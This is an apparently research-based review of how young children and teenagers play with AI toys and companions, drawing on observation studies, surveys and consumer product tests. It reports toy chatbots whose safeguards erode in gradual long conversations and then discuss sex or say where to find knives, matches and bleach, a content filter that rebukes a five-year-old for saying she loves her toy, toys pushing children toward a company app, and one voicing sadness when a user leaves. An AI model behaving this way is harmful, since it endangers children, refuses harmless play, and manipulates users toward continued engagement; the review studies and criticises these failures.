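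Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, observed eight older children, aged six to eleven, who already belonged to a University of Washington group that helps researchers design technology. At each of two sessions in October 2025, the children had 45 minutes to play with Gabbo, Grem or Grok, all made by Curio, and to finish comic strips about AI toys. The team analysed about 262 minutes of video, along with logs of what the children and the toys said.

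In the study by Xiao and colleagues, 76 children aged seven to nine at an American summer school each wrote a character for a familiar toy and talked to it over two weeks. They did this on a website that showed the toy's photograph beside the conversation, not with a shop-bought AI toy. The study therefore can't show how children cuddle or carry a talking toy, but it shows what happens when the child, and not a company, decides the toy's character.

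### When a child says "I'm sad"

A three-year-old boy told the AI toy Gabbo, "I'm sad". The toy told him not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. Goodacre and Gibson thought this reply might have signalled to him that his sadness was unimportant.

Press accounts differ on what went wrong. According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), the toy misheard what was said as "you're sad" and replied to that. *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* describes a parent saying "You're sad" to a child, and the toy answering as if the parent had been talking to it. These may be two incidents or two versions of the same one. Better speech recognition would fix the first error, but the second is harder to fix because the toy would have to identify who was talking to whom.

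Goodacre's larger worry is that a child will confide in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. The filmed sessions couldn't test this because adults were there throughout. The toy also had little chance to comfort anyone, since the children were playing at a children's centre and the toy was new to them. The blanket experiments suggest that an object comforts a child largely because of the child's history with it.

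Even so, many of the children hugged and kissed Gabbo, and some said they loved it. When a five-year-old girl said this, Gabbo replied with "a friendly reminder" to keep to "the guidelines provided". Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, attributes the reply to a content filter. Gibson told Dezeen that it might be overcompensation. The filter is presumably there to stop unsuitable talk, but it was triggered by something small children ordinarily say to soft toys, and the girl couldn't have understood the reply.

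The hugs are weak evidence that conversation makes children grow attached. Goodacre cautioned that they might simply reflect a vivid imagination, and the experiment with the robot dog AIBO supports her, because children there were just as affectionate towards an ordinary stuffed dog. The preprint *A super-duper awesome pet*, which used the same methods with children of the same age, also found that the children were curious about what the toy could perceive, so some of the affection came from children who were still finding out what the toy was.

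Some older children expected a talking toy to cheer people up. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, 16 of the 71 designs the team could analyse gave the toy a job such as calming someone down, keeping them company or making them happy. One child wanted a guitar that would play when somebody was sad. When another child's toy refused a request to make them happy, the child wrote back, "listen yes you can".

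### An imaginary present

Pretend play with Gabbo mostly failed. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present, then changed the subject. When children asked it to pretend to be asleep or to hold a cushion, it said it couldn't. Restin, writing for a retailer's magazine, reports that when a three-year-old girl wanted to put Gabbo to bed, it told her it never got tired and was always ready for more fun.

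A silent toy bear can't open a present either, so the child opens it for the bear, decides what is inside and says whether the bear likes it. Gabbo's answer was true, but it took over the toy's part in the game and then didn't pretend. Similarly, the girl at bedtime could have insisted, as parents do, that Gabbo was only saying it wasn't tired, but she would have been arguing with the toy instead of speaking for it.

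One game did succeed. Gabbo suggested a rocket countdown and said "three", a girl said "two, one", and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!" Goodacre suspects that it worked because the toy had started it. "Is it just that the toy makes the decision and then it's successful?" she asked in *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys*. That pattern would be worrying, but a single success is weak evidence for it. A countdown is also very easy to continue because each number follows from the last, whereas an imaginary present could contain anything.

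The older children in Washington got somewhat better answers. When one girl asked Grem whether it liked "swimming in the dump", Grem said it couldn't swim, but at least went along with the idea by adding that if it could, it would love to swim at a beautiful beach. The children still tended to record such answers as facts about the toy. After Grem said that tic-tac-toe sounded fun but it couldn't draw, a boy wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note and added that he wished it could. Children know without being told that a silent bear can't draw, but they are free to say that it can.

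Children took pretence furthest when they had written the toy's character themselves. One child at the summer school had a toy shark that worked at the Krusty Krab, the burger restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the toy said it was at work with its boss, the child ordered a burger. The toy told a joke about a burger instead, and the child asked where the boss was and whether the shark was off work yet. A child asked a toy Lamborghini what would happen if something fell on it, and the toy said its shiny golden body would probably get a tiny scratch. The child then asked what would happen if the object hit the windscreen instead.

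These children were at least two years older than Goodacre and Gibson's, and they could type, which avoided much of the mishearing, so the comparison can't establish that writing the character caused the difference. It still shows that a language model can stay inside a child's pretence when its instructions describe the character it is supposed to play.

### The characters children wrote

The children set up their toys by describing a job, a personality and some rules. Of the 71 toys, 33 were stuffed animals, 11 were vehicles, 10 were characters from films or television and eight were dolls. The others included a tennis ball and a dumpling.

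| What children asked for | Share of 71 designs |
|---|---|
| **Personality** | |
| Warm or cheerful (kind, friendly, caring, happy) | 67.6% |
| Playful or funny | 40.8% |
| Bold or energetic | 23.9% |
| Calm or gentle | 22.5% |
| Shy or careful | 15.5% |
| **Rules** | |
| Be civil (no bad words, meanness or bullying) | 57.7% |
| Do no harm (don't hurt or upset people) | 38.0% |

Most children combined several qualities, such as "kind and brave" or "friendly and shy". They rarely asked for intelligence or knowledge, although toy companies often advertise both. Many wanted the toy to be useful. The most common job, in 29 designs, was helping or looking after people, which included chores, homework and protection. A few children wanted toys with impossible powers, including a tennis ball that could fly.

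The polite characters in these designs are very different from the imaginary companions that children invent, who hit them on the head or wake them at night. The classroom probably explains some of the difference. The children filled in worksheets with the help of word banks, in a lesson led by a teacher, and a seven-year-old doing that is likely to write "kind". The children may also have had more reason to ask for good manners in advance because they would not control what the toy said, whereas they can stop an imaginary friend's rudeness whenever it stops being funny.

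### Correcting a toy that forgets its own name

Once the toys could talk, the children often tested them. Of the 2,539 messages the children sent, Xiao's team classified 1,541 as tests. About a third of these were about who the toy was (511), and nearly as many were about what it knew (496). The rest tested what it could do (331), what it remembered (141) and how it felt about the child (62).

Children also kept inventing the character as they talked. In 27 of the 68 conversation records, a child told the toy something about who it was. One wrote "my name is Isabella your name is Mia" and asked the toy its name the next day, and it answered correctly. Another built the name Stitch Hawaii McCauley piece by piece, gave the toy a sister called Angel and asked it to repeat its "whole full name". Nineteen children tried to trick their toys by saying something false, for example that the caterpillar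 in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* ate its two pears on a Wednesday.

The team then looked for moments when a toy clearly departed from what a child expected. They counted a moment only if there was evidence of the expectation, such as a rule the child had written or the child's objection. They found 58 such moments, involving 30 children.

| What went wrong | Episodes | How children responded |
|---|---|---|
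| Toy forgot or contradicted something about itself or the child | 36 | Corrected or reminded it in 34 |
| Toy misunderstood, ignored or refused a request | 12 | Repeated or pressed the request in all 12 |
| Toy got a fact or part of a story wrong | 7 | Corrected it in all 7, and tested it again in 6 |
| Toy's abilities or limits differed from those expected | 3 | No separate figure |

The children almost always tried to fix the toy by talking to it. One told a toy "Your name is Will", then asked its name to check that the correction had worked. Another accused a toy of lying when it denied that the caterpillar had eaten on Thursday. Children gave up in only five episodes. They went back to the settings and rewrote the description in only three, although they could have done so at any time. In one of those three, a child had made a toy fisherman that denied being a fisherman. The child rewrote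 its purpose, asked "What about now?", and had to rewrite it again.

How often these toys failed is weak evidence of how commercial products perform. The website used a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which received only the last dozen messages and a summary of earlier ones. For one lesson about AI mistakes, teachers switched on a feature that added false details to some answers, so a few of the seven factual episodes may have been deliberate. The children's reactions are more informative. The children kept asserting what they had decided about the toy and expected it to comply.

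This looks different from how children treat companions that have no voice of their own. In the 1993 study of imaginary companions, a friend's hair changed from purple to white between interviews, and nothing suggests that this bothered the child. The children at the summer school, by contrast, treated a change of name as a fault to correct. Both cases fit Winnicott's rule that the object must never change unless the child changes it. They also suggest a practical limit on customisation. A settings page gave the summer-school children a say in who the toy was, but when it departed from that identity, most of them wanted to correct it by talking to it.

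### "Go to bed"

Children using the Curio toys in Washington had more trouble making a toy stop than making it talk. The researchers had told them to say "go to sleep" to switch a toy off. A boy the paper calls Elias said "Go to bed", and the toy kept going. He asked whether it could go to bed "for like two seconds". The toy shut down after more help from an adult, and he later complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

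Even the correct command did not always work. When a toy played a song that three girls disliked, they told it to stop, then repeated "go to sleep" louder and louder while shaking and banging on it. Goodacre and Gibson saw a related problem with Gabbo, whose microphone is off while it speaks. Some of the younger children carried on regardless, but others lost track of their game, and several became visibly frustrated. According to Restin, the toy also interrupted when a child paused for a second mid-thought.

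Elias and his partner Owen tried to interrupt Grok by giving it orders. One of them told it, "Stop. You're arrested," but the toy kept talking and they eventually gave up. They then chose from the options it had been offering, which were favourite activities, adventures and something funny. They asked for a joke, got one about rocket school and briefly enjoyed themselves.

The toys also steered children towards other Curio products. When children asked for music, a toy told them to use the company's mobile app, although the toy is sold as an alternative to screens. Two of the boys, Joon and Malik, called this "advertising". They said Amazon's voice assistant Alexa interrupted less and responded faster than the toy. When asked about an Alexa with a soft toy attached, Joon thought that would be fine.

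The observations count most clearly against these toys on the function of control. A child can end a game with a silent bear by putting it down, but to stop these toys, a child had to find the right phrase and say it while the toy was listening, and some needed an adult's help. Music may be over-represented among the failures because asking for it was one of the researchers' suggested prompts, but the children wanted the toy to be quiet without being prompted.

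### Getting to know a toy, then insulting it

The Washington children at first treated the toys much as they might treat a new classmate. They asked for a name, a birthday and a favourite colour, often with a "please" or "Can I ask you something?" When a toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one hugged it. They kept track of what they had learned, including that it didn't know Taylor Swift. A girl the paper calls Ivy was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she had wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

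At the summer school, 24 children asked their toys about friendship, with questions such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?" One child asked a toy whether it loved that child, then whether it loved Katie, and then whether it loved Ava. The child may have wanted affection or may have been testing whether the toy would say yes to everybody, and it is unclear from the log which. A toy that says yes to everybody fails that test, but a child who wanted affection may not notice that everybody gets the same answer.

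The Curio toys stayed agreeable however the children treated them. Elias told Grok that he was smarter than it was, and it agreed that he was really smart. He also called it fake. When asked whether it had chocolate on its face, it answered "my favorite candy is you". When Elias said that he was in college and the toy was in pre-K, the American year before kindergarten, it suggested having some fun in pre-K. Other children called the toys ugly or dumb and talked of throwing one in the ocean, but the toys were friendly and often apologised. When Logan accused his toy of being evil, it said it was fun. He asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" and it conceded the point. When Joon repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok, the toy misheard this as "killing rocks" and offered him some information.

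Dangol and colleagues argue that the toy's constant cheerfulness encouraged the children to go further with their insults, because there were no consequences. Another child would have protested or walked off, and children learn from such reactions what others will put up with. The researchers worry that a toy that doesn't react this way may teach young children that any treatment is acceptable.

The sequence of events fits this explanation, but it also fits others. The children were in small groups, and teasing a toy in front of friends gets a laugh whatever the toy says. They were also annoyed with it. In his comic, Joon put Grok in water as a punishment because it "did not work" and "did not listen". No group had a toy that objected to insults, so there is nothing to compare the escalation with. Children are also rough with toys that can't answer. In the AIBO experiment, they were much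 rougher with the stuffed dog than with the robot, and no one took this as evidence that the stuffed dog's silence was teaching them to be cruel.

Winnicott and Dangol's team disagree about what the toy is for. Winnicott wanted the object to survive the child's attacks without retaliating, so on his view a toy should carry on as before. Dangol's team want something closer to a playmate, who has limits. The toys they observed did neither very well, because they responded to being thrown by apologising or complimenting the child.

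Friendship at this age also tends to involve more than two people. Goodacre said that children brought their parents into the play, but that taking turns among three was "virtually impossible" with Gabbo, which sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. In Washington, Owen put Gabbo and Grok side by side to see whether they would talk to each other, but the toys couldn't keep a conversation going. The children there talked to one another constantly, comparing notes, correcting each other and planning the next test. Any friendship they practised in those sessions was mostly with each other, and the toy gave them something to talk about.

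### A secret told and a bill for memory

Dangol's team used comic strips to ask about problems that were unlikely to come up in two short sessions. The researchers wrote seven scenarios that stopped at an awkward moment, and the children drew or described what happened next. In one, a child tells a toy a secret and the toy mentions it in front of the family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy, then throwing it in the bin. Ivy thought the toy should apologise. She put it in the playroom by itself and decided not to tell it any more secrets.

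In another strip, the toy has forgotten the names of the child's friends and offers a paid plan to extend its memory. Sofia had it charge $4.99 a month. She accepted its excuse that school had been a long time ago, but questioned the price: "ok good point but would I really need to pay". She bargained with the toy as though it had set the price itself. A company that sold memory this way would be selling through a toy that the child regards as a friend.

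Children could react differently to the same problem. In one comic strip, a toy told a familiar story differently. Ivy kept prompting it until it produced the right version, about a robot sailing across the Milky Way, while Joon had the toy thrown into the ocean and wrote that Grok was overpriced. When a toy called an upset child a cry baby, Sofia objected, then fetched her sister.

The researchers invented these scenarios and chose ones in which something goes wrong, so the reactions don't show that toys betray secrets or how a child would behave if one did. But the scenarios about secrets and payment have no counterpart in play with a silent companion. An imaginary friend can't repeat what a child tells it, and many of the British five-year-olds who described one said that nobody else knew about the friend.

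### Which faults better models would remove

Some of these failures already look dated, because Goodacre and Gibson filmed in spring 2025 and language models have improved a great deal since. A Curio representative told WIRED that misunderstandings and limits in imaginative play were areas where the technology "continues to improve". That is a reasonable defence for some of the incidents. One way to identify the rest is to ask what would still be wrong if the toy understood every word perfectly.

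| Incident | What better technology could fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sad" gets a cheerful reply | Mishearing, and confusion about who is speaking | Somebody other than the child decides whether to stay with the sadness or move on |
| Toy can't open the present | Literal answers to pretend offers | The toy may decide what is in the box |
| "Go to bed" doesn't work | Fixed commands, and a microphone that is off during speech | The maker may gain from longer play |
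| Toy forgets its name | Weak memory | The maker can alter the character or charge for memory |
| Insults get compliments | Failure to notice teasing | The maker decides what the toy should put up with |

The imaginary present is the clearest case. The summer-school toys handled burgers and falling objects with a small, freely available model, so Gabbo's refusal probably had more to do with its instructions and filters than with the limits of language models. A newer toy might well thank the child and admire the lovely red fire engine inside. That would be better than ending the game, but the child may have imagined a kitten. She could object, as she would with another child, but with a silent bear she wouldn't need to.

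R.J. Cross, who directs a programme on online life at PIRG, makes a similar distinction. She considers unsuitable content fixable, in contrast to "the problems when the tech gets too good", such as a toy that promises to be a child's best friend. The observations partly support her, because the toys' clumsiness seems to have protected some children from taking them too seriously. Elias called Grok fake after it failed to notice that he was mocking it, and one of the girls shook Grem and concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work." A toy that never misheard children or lost track of the conversation would give them fewer such clues.

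The faults that would remain come from the toy directing play toward aims the child didn't choose. In the sessions these aims were small, such as keeping the fun going, proposing another activity or sending children to an app. A language model doesn't have to do any of this. It does so because someone at a company wants it to, or at least doesn't mind, so better models alone won't remove these faults, though different instructions could remove some. Even a toy with the most modest instructions would add ideas that didn't come from the child whenever it spoke. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a child gains from supplying both sides of the conversation, which research on imaginary companions hasn't settled.

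### Small groups and a single brand

Observing 14 children can show that something can happen, but not how often. If one child in 20 reacted to Gabbo with real distress, a group of 14 would have about an even chance of including no such child. The eight children in Washington were used to criticising technology with adults, and the researchers asked them for dislikes and design ideas, so they may have been quicker than most to find fault.

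Every shop-bought toy in these studies came from Curio, and a toy with a button to hold down, or one that listened while it spoke, might have caused far fewer quarrels about stopping. Unlike the AIBO experiment, none of the studies gave the same children a silent toy for comparison. They therefore show that some of the children's attempts at pretend play failed, but not how much pretend play Gabbo displaced.

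*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four research databases for studies of generative AI toys designed for children aged five and under. Seven of the 346 results qualified. They covered teaching children about AI, designing the toys, and users' experience of them. The review found little to no evidence of how the toys affect young children's education, development, mental health or privacy. It therefore supports neither the makers' claims about learning nor predictions of lasting harm.

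Children may behave quite differently with an AI toy over a longer period at home than in a session with researchers. In an article for Brookings, an American research institute, one of the writers describes two children aged five and six with an AI soft toy over several days. They named it Gremmy, tied a bow round one ear and put it in a doll's bed beside their other stuffed animals. They came back to it throughout the day, and days later one of them mentioned something it had taught her. This is a single family, but the children looked after the toy much as others look after a silent bear, which suggests that a toy's voice doesn't necessarily prevent that kind of play once the novelty wears off. When the battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house by himself without the toy suggesting that he ask a grown-up.

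## Surveys and interviews with families, teenagers and educators

The play sessions with shop-bought toys in London and Washington involved 22 children in total, while surveys have reached thousands of families and teenagers. Researchers have also interviewed a few parents at length. Together, the surveys and interviews show much more broadly who uses AI companions and what adults hope and fear about them, but not how the companions affect children.

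### How many children use AI companions

The highest figures for toys come from broad questions. The Independent's *New survey reveals half of UK children own AI-enabled toy or device* (2026) describes a British Standards Institution poll in which half of children aged 16 and under had an AI-enabled toy or learning device. A learning device might be a tablet with a maths tutor, so we can't conclude that half of British children own a talking toy.

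A December 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,004 American parents of children aged eight and under found that nearly half had bought or considered buying an AI toy or other AI device for children, not counting voice assistants such as Alexa. Another 43% had none and didn't intend to buy one.

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot, as had 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Children and Screens, an American institute, cites a 2026 study by Anne Maheux and colleagues that found much lower rates, 20% for preteens and 9% for eight- and nine-year-olds. The Common Sense survey counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot, which may explain some of the gap. Neither study's figures measure companionship, because children also use chatbots for homework and fun.

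In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. Of these teenagers, 72% had used one at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. The survey described AI companions as "digital friends or characters" for personal conversation, and also counted ChatGPT and similar tools when teenagers used them as companions.

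| How teenagers used or viewed AI companions (several answers allowed) | Share of all 1,060 |
|---|---|
| As a tool or program | 46% |
| For conversation or social practice | 18% |
| For emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| For role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| For romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

Nearly half chose "tool or program", although the survey's instructions excluded tools that just answer questions. Some were probably thinking of ordinary chatbots, so 72% likely overstates how many teenagers have had a companion in the usual sense. Only 9% said they treated one as a friend.

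Among teenagers who had used AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, and 6% spent more time with the AI. A third had discussed something important with an AI instead of a person, about half of them only once or twice. Another widely quoted result is that 31% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. That figure covers all 1,060 respondents, 28% of whom had never used an AI companion, so it's unclear what some of them were comparing.

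Axios' *AI companions* reports that Aura, which sells online safety services to families, has called AI "the new imaginary friend" and that children used it for companionship 42% of the time. The 42% appears to be a share of use, not of children, so it doesn't contradict the 9%. Aura also has a commercial interest in parents being worried.

### Loneliness and AI use

In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Among children who used AI, 48% of those who found it hard to make friends had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who found it easy.

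Lonely children may turn to AI, or heavy use may leave children with less time for friends. Older teenagers use AI more often and may be lonelier for other reasons. Common Sense Media acknowledges that one survey can't settle this. It plans to repeat the survey with new groups of children, which will show whether the pattern changes but not whether a particular child becomes lonelier after starting to use AI. Researchers would have to follow the same children over time to learn that.

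Children with imaginary companions, by contrast, tend to be less shy than other children. This might mean that AI attracts different children, or serves a different need. But the comparison is rough, because most studies of imaginary companions involve much younger children, and the AI use in this survey includes homework.

Only 5% of children would turn to a chatbot first to discuss their feelings. Even among those who often felt lonely, the figure was only 14%, compared with 3% among those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. More than a third of the children who used AI had discussed feelings with it at least once, so many evidently do this occasionally but still prefer to talk to someone they know.

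### Characters that teenagers write themselves

Many teenagers on Character.AI invent their own companions. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied the app's official server on Discord, an online chat platform, in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. They analysed 4,172 self-introductions and 148 other posts by users who said they were under 18. Of the 2,110 people who gave an age under 18 in their introductions, 59% had created at least one character.

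Some of these "characters" were whole settings. A 14-year-old made a troupe of travelling actors, and a 13-year-old made an adventure camp. Another teenager's story about a half-blood cursed spirit grew to the length of three books. Few teenagers described a long relationship with a single companion. One user's favourite was a character from the series *Murder Drones* in November and Pure Vanilla Cookie by February.

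Others wanted comfort, often from a character they already loved. One user's "period comfort bot" was Percy Jackson, the hero of a children's book series. Another felt low and turned to a character who suggested talking to a friend at school. Teenagers also recreated people and situations from their own lives, including an annoying younger sister and a trio of "fake friends" who left the user out.

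The teenagers didn't always want the characters to be nice. Some wanted to insult them or be insulted, and one complained that villains would "suddenly have morals". Blake and colleagues argue that filters should account for why a teenager wants dark material, since the same cruel character might be a joke for one user and a way of working through a painful experience for another. That distinction makes sense, but forum posts can't show whether the play helped or harmed them.

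### How far this resembles an imaginary friend

These characters resemble imaginary companions in some ways. The teenagers invent them, give them faults and use them to rehearse difficult relationships. The teenagers often change favourites, but this doesn't rule out the comparison, because some younger children also have many imaginary companions, each for a short time. However, most of the favourites the teenagers named came from games, anime and other existing fiction. Many teenagers also played a character of their own in the story, which makes the activity more like writing fan fiction with a partner.

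The main difference is that the language model writes the character's replies. Teenagers complained that the model ignored what they had decided. A 13-year-old objected that characters kept getting jealous, contrary to their descriptions. Characters written as siblings tried to start romances by insisting that the user's character was adopted. One user described a foster father character who kept touching the user's 16-year-old character when she wanted comfort.

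Blake and colleagues suspect that the unwanted romance came from the model's training data or the company's instructions. The children at the American summer school also argued with their toys, but mostly about names and facts.

Users therefore share authorship with the app, to varying degrees. A teenager who writes the setting and steers each scene has much of the control that a child has over an imaginary companion, while one who picks a ready-made boyfriend from the app's list has much less.

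The study can't show how common each kind of use is, because people who join a forum to discuss an app are likely to be its keenest users, and they chose what to tell their peers. They hardly mentioned romantic partners, although such characters were popular on the app. They may have had little interest in these characters or been embarrassed to discuss them. In November 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s.

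### What parents hope for and require

*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of parents' views. It is based on one-hour video interviews with ten American parents, each with two children, mostly aged 4 to 12. The researchers described a chatbot that could play a patient, a teacher or a dragon. Parents could set it up and test it in an app. Parents saw the same features as both useful and worrying.

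| Feature | What parents hoped | What parents feared |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a character | A child who finds socialising hard could practise conversations | It could take the place of friends or parents |
| Responds to the child | It could keep a game going when a parent is tired or busy | It would agree with everything, so the child would never face a conflict |
| Adapts to the child | It could suit the child's interests and way of communicating | The child could become attached to it |

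Seven of the ten thought AI could ease some of the work of parenting, and three admitted that playing with small children was sometimes mentally exhausting. One felt guilty at the thought of handing over the job. Nine worried about emotional attachment, and one of them feared that children, who naturally grow out of dolls and soft toys, might not grow out of something so human-like. Winnicott's account of how transitional objects fade raises the same concern.

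Overall, five parents were against the idea, three wanted to join in the play themselves, and two wanted to know more about how the system worked. Their requirements included:

- strong built-in safeguards, which seven parents asked for
- control over characters, topics and playing time
- alerts if the conversation left the story, and regular summaries of what had happened
- evidence from child psychologists about long-term effects
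- language a child can understand, and feelings that fit the story

One parent would accept a character who was sad because it had been hurt in an adventure, but not one who was simply depressed and spoiled the game. Another did not want the character to look realistically human. Parents disagreed about whether it should seem like another child or a responsible adult. One parent wanted it to remain a partner in the imaginary world and not help with decisions about school.

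Interviews with ten parents can show a range of opinion but not how common each view is, and nine of the ten had graduate or professional degrees. The questions may also have influenced the answers. The description mentioned an app for parents, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge could have prompted requests for parental controls. One illustrated scenario showed a child calling an AI toy a best friend, so it's unclear how many parents would have mentioned attachment unprompted.

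*How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children*, the larger American survey, by the polling firm SSRS, reports a similar result on friendship. Most parents did not want AI toys to act as friends, though nearly one in five did, a minority large enough to support a market. More than eight in ten were concerned about toys collecting their child's personal information.

Parents' worries don't always make them cautious. In the British poll, 47% of parents thought their child would be better off without access to AI, yet 54% would allow unsupervised play with an AI toy, more than would let their child play outside unsupervised. Some parents may see a toy indoors as the safer choice even if they dislike it.

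### What early-years staff think

The Cambridge researchers who filmed children with Gabbo also surveyed practitioners who work with children under five. Nearly half did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said their sector needed more guidance, according to the University of Cambridge. Jenny Gibson said people in the focus groups repeatedly expressed distrust of technology companies.

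The consultation paper *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that participants saw a possible role for AI toys in language and communication but thought friendship was an inappropriate role for them. They were fearful about privacy and safeguarding, mainly because so much was unknown. They also worried that only families who could afford the toys would benefit.

Ying Xu's storybook experiment gives some support to the practitioners' hope about language. But the conversational agent in that experiment discussed a particular book, and a toy that chats about anything might teach less. The practitioners' answers are better evidence that nurseries need advice than that the toys help or harm children.

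### What parents don't hear about

Parents can't reliably report on their children's private companions. Mothers in the British study confirmed only half of the imaginary friends their five-year-olds described. Parents may know just as little about a teenager's AI companion. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something they felt was wrong or not meant for their age, and only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

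Asking teenagers directly helps, but their answers can be incomplete or mistaken. Among those who had used AI companions, 12% said one reason was that they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family, and they may not want to tell researchers those things either. Others may not notice that a habit has changed them, or may blame AI for a bad year that had other causes.

There is no comparable survey of four-year-olds, and teenagers' answers are a poor substitute because teenagers can choose an app, write a character and call it a tool, while a four-year-old usually gets a character that adults have chosen and may still be working out whether the toy has a mind. Among teenagers, 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted AI companions' advice, compared with 20% of 15- to 17-year-olds. Younger children might trust it even more, but the survey can't show by how much.

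### Where the fears match what children do

Some of what researchers have seen fits parents' fear that children will become attached to AI. Small children were affectionate towards Gabbo, though they are also affectionate towards silent toys. Less evidence so far supports the further fear that AI will replace people. Most teenagers spend more time with friends than with AI, and the children in Washington mostly used the toys as something to talk about with one another. But a few short play sessions couldn't have revealed a gradual withdrawal from people, and averages for teenagers could hide the few who do withdraw.

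How much to worry about imagination depends on who controls the character. Gabbo cut short a game by refusing an imaginary present, while children and teenagers who wrote their own characters often invented a great deal. Fears about romance are partly misdirected, because although some teenagers do seek it, many on Discord complained about characters that started it uninvited. A third of the AI companion users in Robb and Mann's survey had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

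One parent told Oh and colleagues that AI robots will "just do anything you say". The toys in Washington were that compliant when children insulted them, but they kept talking when children told them to stop.

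## Product tests, withdrawn companions and the laws that followed

Parents hear only part of what an AI toy says to their child. In the survey that accompanied Common Sense Media's toy assessment, 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% weren't sure. Consumer groups therefore buy the toys, talk to them as a child might and record the answers. Their findings have led shops to drop products and have been used to argue for a four-year halt to sales in California.

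### Adults posing as children

A tester first sets up the toy for a child of a given age. PIRG's team told Curio's Grok and Miko 3 that the user was five, while Common Sense Media used accounts for ages 6 to 13. Its guide, *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, describes both single questions and exchanges of several turns. For toys, Common Sense Media's researchers combined prepared questions with free play, then judged the replies against its own standard of what suits a child.

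In 2025, PIRG examined unsuitable content, features that prolong use, privacy and parental controls. To test for unsuitable content, Murray and colleagues asked about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, then tried again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They included the longer conversations because a chatbot's safeguards often fail when someone approaches a forbidden subject gradually.

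This method is good at finding failures but can't show how often children encounter them, because testers know which subjects to try and they persist. Children also run into problems that no adult would think to look for. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game meant for players 17 and over. A tester who asked it to dance got an answer about taunting opponents in the game.

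### What the toys told the testers

PIRG bought four toys in 2025 but could fully test only three, because the fourth couldn't hold an internet connection. In short exchanges, all three tended to deflect questions about sex and drugs or refer the user to an adult. They answered more readily when asked where to find dangerous objects. Grok suggested places to look for plastic bags, and Miko 3 suggested places to look for bags and matches. FoloToy's bear Kumma listed likely places to find knives, pills, matches and bags, sometimes while advising the user to ask an adult.

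The toys differed more clearly in longer conversations. Grok readily discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology but refused to let its imaginary warriors carry weapons. Kumma described sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the tester hadn't mentioned. FoloToy then temporarily suspended sales of its AI toys. Harding (2025) reports in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that OpenAI also suspended the company.

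PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. According to Daily Voice, two gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous things. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, suggested where to find bleach, knives, batteries and plastic bags. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Kumma now ended unsuitable conversations, even long ones.

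Alilo's bunny had also given sexually explicit answers in 2025, and the company said that December it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Kumma's maker greatly improved its toy within a year, but the bunny shows that a promise to improve a toy can't be relied on until someone tests it again. Another of the seven, a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo, unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, even in a mode that its maker says prevents this.

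For its January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media tested Curio's Grem, Miko 3 and a soft toy called Bondu, and rated 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. These included content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role play. The organisation advises against AI toys for children aged 5 and under, and recommends caution for those aged 6 to 12.

The 27% comes from a test that included questions specifically about sensitive subjects, so it doesn't measure the share of bad replies in ordinary play. A child may mostly ask for jokes and animal noises, which the assessment found many toys could handle. Common Sense Media contrasts the figure with the 4% of parents who reported something inappropriate and concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents think. But this compares a share of replies with a share of families. If 27% of everyday replies were unsuitable,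 a child who had 50 exchanges a day would hear about 13 unsuitable replies daily, and far more parents would probably have noticed.

### Saying goodbye to a toy

PIRG also tested how the toys responded when a tester said they had to leave. Miko 3 once answered that it was fine and it would come along. When a tester asked how it would feel, it said, "I would feel very sad if you went away". When another said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video, though Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company, Miko, had designed it to do this. Grok sometimes said a cheerful goodbye and sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. Kumma accepted the goodbye and said it would be there whenever the user wanted to talk.

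Miko 3's sad reply answered the tester's question directly, whereas the toy in Washington didn't recognise a boy's command to "go to bed". Most of the children who heard the robot Robovie complain about the closet later said that it had feelings, which suggests that children may take such talk seriously. But PIRG's testers were adults who left when they liked, so their results can't show whether a five-year-old would stay longer.

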